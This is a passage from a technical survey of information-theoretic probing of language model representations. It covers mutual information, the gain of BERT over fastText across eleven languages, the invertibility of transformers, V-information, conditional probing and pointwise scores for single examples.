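$$G = I(X;Y) - I(c(X);Y) = H(Y|c(X)) - H(Y|X)$$

The entropy of the label appears in both mutual informations and cancels. Someone who already has X can compute c(X), so being told c(X) as well makes no difference, and H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X, c(X)). Substituting this gives

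$$G = H(Y|c(X)) - H(Y|X, c(X)) = I(X;Y\,|\,c(X))$$

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about the label once c(X) is known. It can't be negative, because extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average. This proves the data-processing inequality for any function c.

A word might be a noun three times out of four and a verb otherwise. Knowing only the word then leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about its tag. If the context always determines the tag, the gain from context for that word is 0.811 bits. If one word in ten behaves like this and each of the rest always has the same tag, the average gain is only 0.081 bits.

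### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain of multilingual BERT over fastText, a method that assigns each word one vector regardless of context. They fitted a separate probe to each kind of vector, with the same search over 50 networks as before, and subtracted the cross-entropies. Besides parts of speech they tested dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as "nominal subject". For this task the probe received the vectors of both words. The figures are in bits, with the gain as a percentage of the label's entropy in brackets:

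| Language | BERT cross-entropy, part of speech | fastText cross-entropy, part of speech | Estimated gain, part of speech | Estimated gain, dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
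| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT did better on part-of-speech labels in only five of the eleven languages (Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu). It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but by less than 5% in five of them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes part-of-speech labelling a poor task for studying what context adds.

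BERT's advantage looks smaller as a percentage of the label's total entropy than as a percentage of fastText's cross-entropy. For English dependency labels, BERT's gain of 0.55 bits over fastText is 12% of the total entropy of 4.48 bits. But fastText already accounts for about 3.5 of those bits, leaving a cross-entropy of 1.00. BERT cuts this by more than half, to 0.45.

### How a non-negative quantity came out negative

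The true gain can't be below zero, yet six of the part-of-speech estimates are. Each cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by a KL divergence, so subtracting one cross-entropy from the other gives

$$\hat{G} = G + \mathrm{KL}_{c} - \mathrm{KL}_{x}$$

where KL_x is the average divergence for the probe on the full representation and KL_c the one for the probe on the simplified vector. The estimate is negative when the BERT probe falls short of its ideal by more than the fastText probe does, and the true gain is too small to make up the difference. In Turkish the estimate is −0.13 bits. Apart from sampling error, the BERT probe's divergence must therefore be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues give the same explanation, and attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning to identify words from BERT's vectors with a finite training set.

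The positive estimates are also unreliable, because each is a difference between two lower bounds on mutual information, and such a difference isn't a bound on anything. Pimentel and colleagues prove that the true gain lies between the estimate minus KL_c and the estimate plus KL_x, but neither divergence can be measured. The gain can't exceed the uncertainty left by the simplified vector, which is at most that vector's cross-entropy. For English parts of speech, where the estimate is 0.16 bits, the cross-entropies therefore guarantee only that the gain is between 0 and 0.39 bits.

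A second comparison in the same experiments also violates the inequality. As another control, Pimentel and colleagues gave the probe a one-hot vector, which marks the word's place in the vocabulary. FastText vectors are a function of the word, so they can't carry more information than its identity. But the fastText probe had lower cross-entropy on parts of speech in all eleven languages, with 0.39 bits against 0.64 in English and 0.19 against 0.80 in Finnish. A one-hot probe can only guess the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data. FastText gives words with similar uses similar vectors, so a probe can generalise from one to another.

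The Korean gain of 0.27 bits, the largest on parts of speech, may be partly due to the same kind of error. Pimentel and colleagues counted the tags for each word in the corpus and estimated that knowing a Korean word leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about its tag. If this estimate were accurate, context could add at most 0.14 bits, and roughly 0.46 of the fastText probe's 0.60 bits would be its own error. They warn that this method underestimates the uncertainty, because a word that occurs once always appears unambiguous. The true limit may therefore be higher, but the data do not rule out that a poor fastText probe produced much of BERT's apparent advantage.

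### The argument that a network's vectors contain what the sentence contains

Pimentel and colleagues go on to argue that, with perfect probes, none of these measurements would be about BERT at all. The argument has three steps:

1. BERT never produces the same vector for two different occurrences of words, whether they are in different sentences or at different positions in one sentence.
2. It follows that a sentence is recoverable from its vectors. BERT therefore has an inverse on the vectors that it produces.
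3. By the data-processing inequality, computing the vectors from the sentence can't add information about the label, and neither can computing the sentence from the vectors. So the two contain the same amount.

With S for the sentence and B(S) for its vectors, the last step is

$$I(S;Y) \geq I(B(S);Y) \geq I(B^{-1}(B(S));Y) = I(S;Y)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. If the first step holds for individual word vectors, the same reasoning applies to them. The gain over a word-level control then equals I(S;Y|W), where W is the word. This is the information the sentence provides about a word's tag beyond the word itself. It is a property of the language, so any other network that keeps its inputs distinct would have the same true gain, even an untrained one.

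The logic is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether the first step is true. Pimentel and colleagues defend that step by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector. This proof is incomplete, because a badly built network could map every sentence to the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove the step for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design of GPT-2 and most large language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is smooth, and it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues exhibit weights for which the distance isn't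 zero, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same vector, and the paper shows that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, though a similar result seems plausible for it. The theorem also covers networks at initialisation, which is consistent with Zhang and Bowman's finding that neighbouring words can be recovered from an untrained network's vectors.

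#### Finite precision

The proof concerns exact real numbers, and Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the limited precision of real computers. A real computer can represent only finitely many vectors, so with an unlimited supply of sentences, some must share a vector. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models, and found none. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They also took the 10 prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Storing the weights of some models at 4 or 8 bits didn't produce collisions either.

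In practice, the uniqueness premise can fail for unusual inputs. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that if one sequence is a copy of another with its last token repeated, the two last-token vectors get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, provided that the effect of positional information fades with distance. The vectors can still differ, so this doesn't contradict the theorem about exact numbers. On a real machine, however, rounding eventually erases the difference, and it does so sooner in the low-precision formats that language models often use. Barbero and colleagues also report that Gemini 1.5, asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, began answering "one" when the string reached a length of about 300. For sentences of ordinary length and variety, the collision tests support the uniqueness premise as a good approximation.

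#### One word's vector or the whole sentence's

Many probes receive the vector of one word, not the whole sequence. The premise covers this case for BERT, since each vector can depend on every word in the sentence. It fails for a left-to-right model, where the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses this property. GPT-2 therefore computes the same vector for "duck" in "I saw her duck under the table" and "I saw her duck on the pond", so no probe on that vector can distinguish the verb in the first sentence from the noun in the second. A word's vector in GPT-2 can contain no more information about the label than the words up to and including it, and only the last position has access to the complete input.

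#### Perfect probes

The equality concerns what an unlimited observer could extract. Recovering a sentence from its vectors is possible, but the procedure is very different from training a small classifier. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues starts at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then does the same at each later position, keeping the tokens already found. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position. In a test on GPT-2, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Nikolaou and colleagues say recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work.

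Słowikowski and Majewski use a slower search that adjusts a continuous stand-in for each token before choosing a real one. Their most thorough setting recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly and took 27.5 seconds per token. An observer who had recovered the sentence would still need to know the language's grammar to assign the tags.

Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". With the restriction to preceding words, this is true of mutual information, which is therefore a poor way to compare layers. Their theorem implies that the complete set of vectors at any layer determines the prompt, so every layer's set has the same amount of label information. Measured differences between these sets must come from the probes or from sampling error.

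Pimentel and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, instead of concentrating on the amount of information or the size of the probe. On this view, a representation is good if a probe can readily learn the label from it. They don't define ease of extraction, but they warn against equating it with the number of layers in a probe, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use, is one attempt at a definition.

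### Zhu and Rudzicz's reply

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original dichotomy. They rearrange the formula for the cross-entropy into

$$H_q(Y|X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

They argue that, because the label's entropy is fixed, a low cross-entropy can come from either high mutual information, meaning that the representation is rich, or low KL divergence, meaning that the probe has learned the task.

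The identity shows why comparisons between representations are ambiguous. Suppose that a label has 1 bit of entropy. One representation carries 0.6 bits about the label, and its probe has a divergence of 0.25 bits, so the cross-entropy is 0.65 bits. Another carries 0.5 bits, and its probe has a divergence of 0.05 bits, so the cross-entropy is 0.55 bits. The second representation scores better despite carrying less information about the label, because its probe is closer to the true label probabilities given the representation.

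If the mutual information between the representation and the labels is zero, the probe's cross-entropy can't fall below the label entropy H(Y), however well the probe learns. A cross-entropy below H(Y) therefore proves that the representation contains information about the labels, as Pimentel and colleagues argued.

For a single representation and label, H(Y) and I(X;Y) are the same for every probe, so by Zhu and Rudzicz's own identity the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest divergence. Their further claim that cross-entropy is insufficient for choosing a probe is therefore wrong in this case.

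#### Nearly the same error

Their second claim is that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. To compare them in the same units, Zhu and Rudzicz measure the control task in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Let Z be the random label and KL_Z the average divergence of the probe trained on it. Applying the identity to both tasks and subtracting gives

$$H_q(Z|X) - H_q(Y|X) = I(X;Y) + \left[H(Z) - H(Y) - I(X;Z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}_Z - \mathrm{KL}_x$$

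Apart from the terms in square brackets, which don't depend on the probe, the difference deviates from the mutual information by KL_x − KL_Z. The estimated gain from a control function deviates from the true gain by KL_x − KL_c. Each error is the divergence on the real task minus the divergence on the control, so it is small when the probe fits both about equally well.

Zhu and Rudzicz get from similar errors to equivalent ones by assuming perfect randomisation, meaning that the random label is independent of the representation and the randomised representation is independent of the real label. Both control divergences then reduce to the probe's error on the overall label frequencies, which is easy to make small. Neither original method meets these conditions. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the word determines the random label, so if the vector identifies the word, the probe's whole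 cross-entropy on the task is divergence. Their linear probe got 28.8% of the control labels wrong, and each mistake adds at least 1 bit to the total loss, so KL_Z was at least 0.288 bits.

The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues preserve each word's identity, and with it most of the information about its part of speech. Even when the control function assigned each word a fixed random vector, a probe reduced the uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags from 3.61 bits to 0.72.

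A large KL_Z also widens the gap between the control task and the real one. A researcher who picks the probe with the widest gap may therefore pick one that is bad at the control task, without estimating the true mutual information any more accurately. Pimentel and colleagues avoid this when they estimate the gain by choosing each of their two probes separately to minimize its cross-entropy.

#### Evidence from 10,000 settings

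Zhu and Rudzicz tested the agreement between selectivity and gain by training probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings, averaging each over four random seeds. The settings included the size of the probe, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the weight decay, which penalises large weights. The labels were part-of-speech tags that spaCy assigned automatically to English, French and Spanish text. They scored each combination by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in cross-entropy. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they rank the combinations identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

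| Language | Selectivity and gain | Control task: accuracy and cross-entropy | Control function: accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1615 | 0.1334 | 0.1763 |
| French | 0.0906 | 0.0606 | 0.1295 |
| Spanish | 0.1360 | 0.0560 | 0.1254 |

The EMNLP version of Zhu and Rudzicz's paper reports the same figures as the preprint, and both versions describe the two criteria as agreeing highly. However, a correlation of 0.16 is usually read as very weak agreement, because it means that one ranking accounts for under 3% of the variation in the other.

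Zhu and Rudzicz defend the result by comparing it with the two right-hand columns, which they call very strong baselines. Each column gives the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single control method, which one would expect to be high. But these correlations are just as low, from 0.056 to 0.176, so the baselines are weak and matching them is little evidence that the criteria are equivalent. The low correlations suggest that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy reorders the probes almost completely.

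Their plots support the claimed equivalence somewhat better. Both criteria favoured a small amount of weight decay and, without it, a single hidden layer of about 40 units. This broad agreement about which settings work is compatible with a low correlation over the whole sweep, but it is a much weaker result than equivalence.

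## Information that a limited predictor can use

By the data-processing argument, a network's vectors carry no more information about a label than the sentence itself, and usually no less. Mutual information therefore can't show that one representation makes the label easier to predict than another. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that can, predictive V-information, which later papers also call usable information. It replaces the ideal observer, who can carry out any computation, with one limited to predictors from a stated family, V.

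### The definition

A predictive family V is a set of functions that turn a representation x into a probability for each label, q(y|x). Each function must also give probabilities without a representation, q(y|∅), where ∅ is an empty input. The family of linear probes, for example, contains one function for every choice of the matrix W and the vector b.

The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

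$$H_V(Y|X) = \inf_{q\in V}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left[-\log_2 q(y|x)\right]$$

The symbol "inf" stands for infimum, which is the minimum or, if no member reaches it, the limit that members can approach. A softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, so even on perfectly separable labels a linear probe only approaches a cross-entropy of 0. The V-entropy is the same quantity without the representation, and V-information is the difference:

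$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{q\in V}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left[-\log_2 q(y|\varnothing)\right], \qquad I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X)$$

The family must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a member ever outputs a distribution over the labels, the family must also contain a member that outputs that distribution for every input, including the empty one. Linear probes satisfy this because setting W to zero leaves softmax(b), which doesn't depend on x.

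Without optional ignorance, V-information can be negative. Suppose a family has a single member, which gives label A a probability of 0.9 for vectors on the left, 0.1 for vectors on the right and 0.5 for the empty input. If the label is a fair coin toss unrelated to the vector, the cross-entropy is 1 bit without the vector and 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits with it, so the V-information is −0.737 bits. The condition requires the family to include a member that always answers 0.5, which lowers the conditional V-entropy to 1 bit and raises the V-information to 0.

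Most probe families can match the overall label frequencies, so for them H_V(Y) equals H(Y). The decomposition of cross-entropy into conditional entropy and KL divergence then gives

$$I_V(X\to Y) = I(X;Y) - \inf_{q\in V}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

V-information is therefore the mutual information minus the smallest average divergence that the family allows.

### How computation creates usable information

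Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with RSA encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a private key can easily decrypt it. An observer with unlimited time could work out the private key and recover every message. The encrypted text and the plain text therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic.

Now let V be a family of ordinary text classifiers. To put numbers on the example, suppose there are two equally common topics, the plain text determines the topic, and the best classifier in V has a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on plain text. The plain text then has 0.8 bits of V-information about the topic. On encrypted text, no classifier in V does noticeably better than giving each topic a probability of 0.5, so the V-information is about 0. With t for decryption,

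$$I(t(X);Y) = I(X;Y) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I_V(t(X)\to Y) = 0.8 \text{ bits}, \qquad I_V(X\to Y) \approx 0$$

Decryption raises the V-information from about 0 to 0.8 bits without changing the mutual information, so V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality. The increase depends on the family V. If V included classifiers that decrypt the text first, the encrypted text would already have 0.8 bits of V-information.

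The same effect occurs with vectors. A linear probe gets 0 bits from the square whose opposite corners share a label. Suppose the corners have coordinates of 1 or −1, with the two coordinates equal at the A corners and different at the B corners. A network layer that multiplied the two coordinates would output 1 for every A and −1 for every B, so a linear probe on that output could get the full bit.

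Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, apply this reasoning to language models. A function that assigns a unique integer to every sentence preserves as much mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does, yet BERT's representation is more useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. In their view, BERT makes information in the sentence easier to use, and V-information measures how much of it a limited predictor can use.

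### Properties

V-information is never negative. Optional ignorance guarantees that the family contains a predictor that ignores x and outputs the best distribution for the empty input, so H_V(Y|X) can't exceed H_V(Y). V-information is zero when the representation and the label are independent, but it can also be zero when the label depends entirely on the representation, as the square shows.

Enlarging the family V never raises either V-entropy. If both the smaller and the larger family can match the label frequencies, H_V(Y) is the same for each, so the larger family has at least as much V-information. V-information equals mutual information when V contains p, because the smallest divergence is then zero. The family of all possible predictors meets this condition, but so does any smaller family that includes p.

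Unlike mutual information, V-information is not symmetric, so its notation uses an arrow to show direction. Modern cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. If h is such a function and V is a family of fast algorithms, the V-information from X to h(X) is far greater than the V-information from h(X) to X.

Some familiar statistics are special cases of V-information. Suppose the label is a number or a vector of numbers, and V contains the predictors that output a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance and a mean that is a linear function of x. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of the Gaussian's variance, V-information equals the label's variance multiplied by R², the share of the label's variance that linear regression explains.

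### The error from a finite sample

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating V-information from N labelled examples. Their estimate, written Î_V, finds the best predictor with and without the representation on those examples and subtracts their average losses. If every log probability that the family can give lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

$$\left|I_V(X\to Y) - \hat{I}_V(X\to Y)\right| \;\leq\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(G_V) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

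The first term accounts for choosing the predictor on the same data used for the estimate. G_V is the set of log-probability functions belonging to the family, and 𝔑_N is its Rademacher complexity. This measures how closely, on average, the best member of the set can match signs of +1 or −1 assigned at random to the N examples. A family that can fit any pattern of signs has a high complexity and can overfit. This term typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second term is the sampling error, which also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It grows with the required confidence and with B, since a larger B lets one example shift the average further.

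For the 24,958 English test words that Pimentel and colleagues used in 2020, the second term alone is 0.34 bits at 95% confidence, assuming no log probability exceeds 10 bits in magnitude. Under the same assumption, the interval for the held-out cross-entropy of a single fixed probe was 0.09 bits. The theorem is useful because the error shrinks as the sample grows for a family of limited complexity, however many dimensions the representation has.

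Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy on held-out examples can't be lower than H_V(Y|X). It can be higher if training doesn't find the best predictor in the family V, and the estimate of usable information is then too low.

### The probe as part of the definition

A linear probe's result of 0 bits on the square is 1 bit too low as an estimate of mutual information, and the remedy is a larger probe. But 0 bits is the correct V-information for linear predictors. The probe's architecture is part of what V-information measures, while the learning rate and the number of training steps are only used to find the best predictor in the family.

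Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of the predictor family V as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. Choosing a linear family, for example, tests whether a linear function followed by a softmax can recover parts of speech. They recommend choosing the family for reasons outside the theory, because V-information gives no reason to prefer any particular family.

V-information also describes the best predictor in a family, not what any existing system does. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information relative to a common family. One makes no classification errors when deployed, and the other is wrong half the time. So a high value in probing doesn't show that the network itself uses the information.

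### Matching the probe to a part of the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose choosing V by giving the probe the same architecture as the component that receives the representation. V then contains the functions that the component could compute, and V-information measures how much information the component could extract. Linear probes are the special case for a final layer that applies a linear function and a softmax.

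They applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. From the vectors of words i and j, a head computes a score and then a weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K x_i)^{\top}(Q x_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

K and Q are matrices that the network learns in training. The probe has the same form and size as a head, but its K and Q start from random values and are trained to predict the sentence's syntax tree, with the network's own weights fixed. Here the label y is the whole tree, a set of links between words and the words they depend on. Its probability is the product of its links' weights, divided by the same product summed over every possible tree:

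$$q(y|x) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in y} w_{ij}}{\sum_{y'}\prod_{(i,j)\in y'} w_{ij}}$$

A sentence has far too many possible trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem gives an efficient way to compute the sum over them. An attention head doesn't compute this sum, so the probe's computation matches the head's only up to the weights.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the total information about the tree with a deep neural network, which gave 31.2 bits per English sentence. These are the results for the best layer of three language models:

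| Model | Best layer | Usable information | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |

The percentages would be lower if the deep network missed some of the information. Still, the experiment distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which mutual information can't do if, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, every contextual representation of a sentence carries the same total information. Their probe extracted most of the tree from the trained models, but much less from an untrained network with BERT's architecture. The same pattern held in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. A more restricted probe with K equal to Q, similar to some used in earlier work, recovered at most 23 bits in English.

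They then put the weights from BERT's own attention heads into the tree formula. No head produced trees that closely resembled the annotated ones. Each head might rely on only part of the syntax, but the result does not establish whether BERT uses the information that its heads could extract.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Probing studies often subtract the score of a baseline, such as a word vector without context, from the representation's score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference can be negative even when the representation supplies exactly the information that the baseline lacks. Suppose a representation encodes only the part of a word's tag that the word itself doesn't determine. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on this representation alone would do worse than one on the word vector.

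Conditional probing avoids the problem by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline vector b joined to the representation x, and the other receives b joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the conditional V-information:

$$I_V(X\to Y\,|\,B) = H_V(Y|B) - H_V(Y|B,X)$$

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on the two contextual layers of ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline. The figures are in bits:

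| Property | Subtracting the baseline, layer 1 | Subtracting the baseline, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on the word vectors halves the gap between the first and second layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage was therefore a loss of information already in the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang had suspected this when they found that word identity was easier to read from the first layer. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the part that was missing from the word vectors persisted much deeper into the network.

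The sentiment row gives an idea of the measurement error. A probe that receives both vectors can ignore the word vector, so in theory conditioning can't lower the result. But the measured value for layer 1 falls from 0.18 to 0.17, which must come from training or sampling error, possibly magnified by rounding. Differences of 0.01 bits in this table therefore mean little.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that conditional probing can also mislead when the data change. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one overall estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a network must infer how much the true effect varies between them, which the input doesn't state. Garg probed for the total weight of the studies, using their reported sampling variances as the baseline and R² as the score.

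When Garg moved to data where sampling noise mattered more, the gain over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that a linear predictor could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation captured about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the smaller gain does not show that it deteriorated. Garg therefore proposes reporting every probe score between a floor, based on what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, based on what the full input can predict. The ceiling usually has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too low makes the representation look better than it is. Garg also used a floor computed from the input text to reexamine four well-known claims about what large language models represent. Some of the claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others.

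### Scoring single examples

V-information is an average, so it can be broken down by example. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the pointwise V-information, or PVI, of an example as

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y) = \log_2 q'(y|x) - \log_2 q(y|\varnothing)$$

Here q′ is the best member of the family with the input, and q is the best without it. PVI is positive when the input raises the probability of the true label and negative when it lowers it.

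The example with two equally common labels shows that individual PVIs can be negative even when their average is positive. The predictor gives the more likely label a probability of 0.9. When that label is correct, the PVI is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits, and when it isn't, the PVI is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, which is the V-information. PVI can also be negative when the prediction is correct. If a label's overall frequency is 0.9 and the input lowers its probability to 0.6, the predictor still chooses that label, but its PVI is −0.585 bits.

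Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to find the hardest examples in datasets, with a fine-tuned language model as the family and the text as the input. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, some of the ten hardest sentences for BERT were mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed.", which was marked ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.510 bits. Since "chew" doesn't need an object, the label is probably wrong. Other sentences in the list had correct labels and were difficult for BERT, so a low PVI is a reason to check a label but doesn't prove it wrong.

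"Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information" compares versions of the same input. In a dataset of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text had 0.724 bits of usable information for BERT. When only 50 potentially offensive words were kept, 0.490 bits remained. Those words therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the usable information, which suggests that a model could score well on the dataset while missing subtler abuse.

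### Comparing networks and tracking changes in text

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) extend V-information to comparisons between representations. They start with stitching, which connects the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained map. If the stitched network performs as well as the second network does alone, the first network's representation contains the information that the second network's upper layers need. Almudévar and Ortega prove that any increase in cross-entropy from stitching equals a conditional V-information. This quantity measures the usable information that the second representation adds to the first when predictors are limited to the second network's upper layers, with or without a map in front of them.

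They also define the similarity of two representations, given a family of maps, as the share of one representation's variance that the best map in the family can predict from the other, taking the lower of the values for the two directions. They computed this for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition models, using three families. The first allowed only rotations and reflections, the second also allowed rescaling, and the third allowed any linear map plus a constant. Similarity rose with each larger family, as it must if training finds the best map, because each family contains the previous one. A statement about how similar two networks are is therefore incomplete without the family of maps used.

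The result also helps to interpret common similarity scores that are defined without reference to a family. CKA and RSA compare patterns of similarity or distance among examples in each network. Both closely followed the measure that allows rotation and rescaling, with R² of 0.937 and 0.912. A third score, SVCCA, reached only 0.650. Almudévar and Ortega tested these relationships only on simple fully connected networks and didn't study transformers.

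V-information is also useful where there is no internal representation to probe. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) studied whether product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, have become easier for AI agents to act on. GPT-5-mini generated an agent's decisions about listings, and an open language model was fine-tuned to predict those decisions, once with the listing text and once without it. After ChatGPT's release, usable information rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information usable by people. The data are observational, so they don't show whether sellers were deliberately writing for machines. The rise means that the text predicted agents' decisions better, which doesn't imply that agents chose the products more often.

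Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding content that looks random to that observer. They intend it mainly as a guide to choosing training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) draws on conditional probing to distinguish information that a representation preserves from information that is useful to a particular predictor.

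### Whether the family can be chosen to suit the conclusion

Researchers choose V, so they could pick a weak family to show that a representation lacks a property, or a powerful one to show that it has it. Xu and colleagues showed that this choice matters in practice when they examined methods that train representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a neural network that tries to predict it. On three standard datasets, the methods hid the attribute well from the type of network used in training, but other types could usually extract more of it, so whether a claim of removal was true depended on the family.

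The choice can also reverse a ranking. Compare the square of four corners with a representation that takes two values, one of which makes label A 90% likely and the other 10% likely:

| Representation | V-information, linear probes | V-information, probes with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners of a square | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two values, 90% and 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

The two-valued representation is better for linear probes, and the square is better for probes with a hidden layer, so which one has more usable information depends on the predictor.

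Defenders of the measure reply that these results answer different questions, and that the definition makes the difference explicit. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of V a "crucial design freedom", because it lets researchers decide what similarity should mean for their application. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, one can validly compare families on the same data, or compare datasets or inputs for the same family. All of these comparisons use bits, so the 1-bit gap between the two families on the square is information that is present but not linearly usable. A comparison is misleading when both the representation and the family change, since either could cause the difference.

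This reply answers the claim that results under different families can't be compared, but it only partly answers the worry that researchers will choose a convenient family. The definition still allows a researcher to try several families and report only the most favourable one. The architectural bottleneck principle reduces this freedom by tying V to a part of the network, although someone still has to choose the part. Selective reporting is also harder if researchers fix the family before seeing the results or report several families together.

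A fair comparison of two families also requires training to come close to the best member of each. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for large language models. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a dataset of sentence pairs, the models' estimates were similar for the first three passes through the data, then fell and diverged as the models overfitted. By the tenth pass, every estimate was at its lowest, even though accuracy had dropped only slightly.

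V-information also does not measure how hard it is to find the best predictor. Suppose the lowest cross-entropy a linear probe can reach is 0.3 bits on each of two representations, but it needs 100 labelled examples to get there on one and 100,000 on the other. If the labels have the same entropy, the two representations have the same V-information. Hewitt and colleagues therefore regard V-information as complementary to description length, which also reflects the number of examples needed.

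## Description length and the cost of learning the labels

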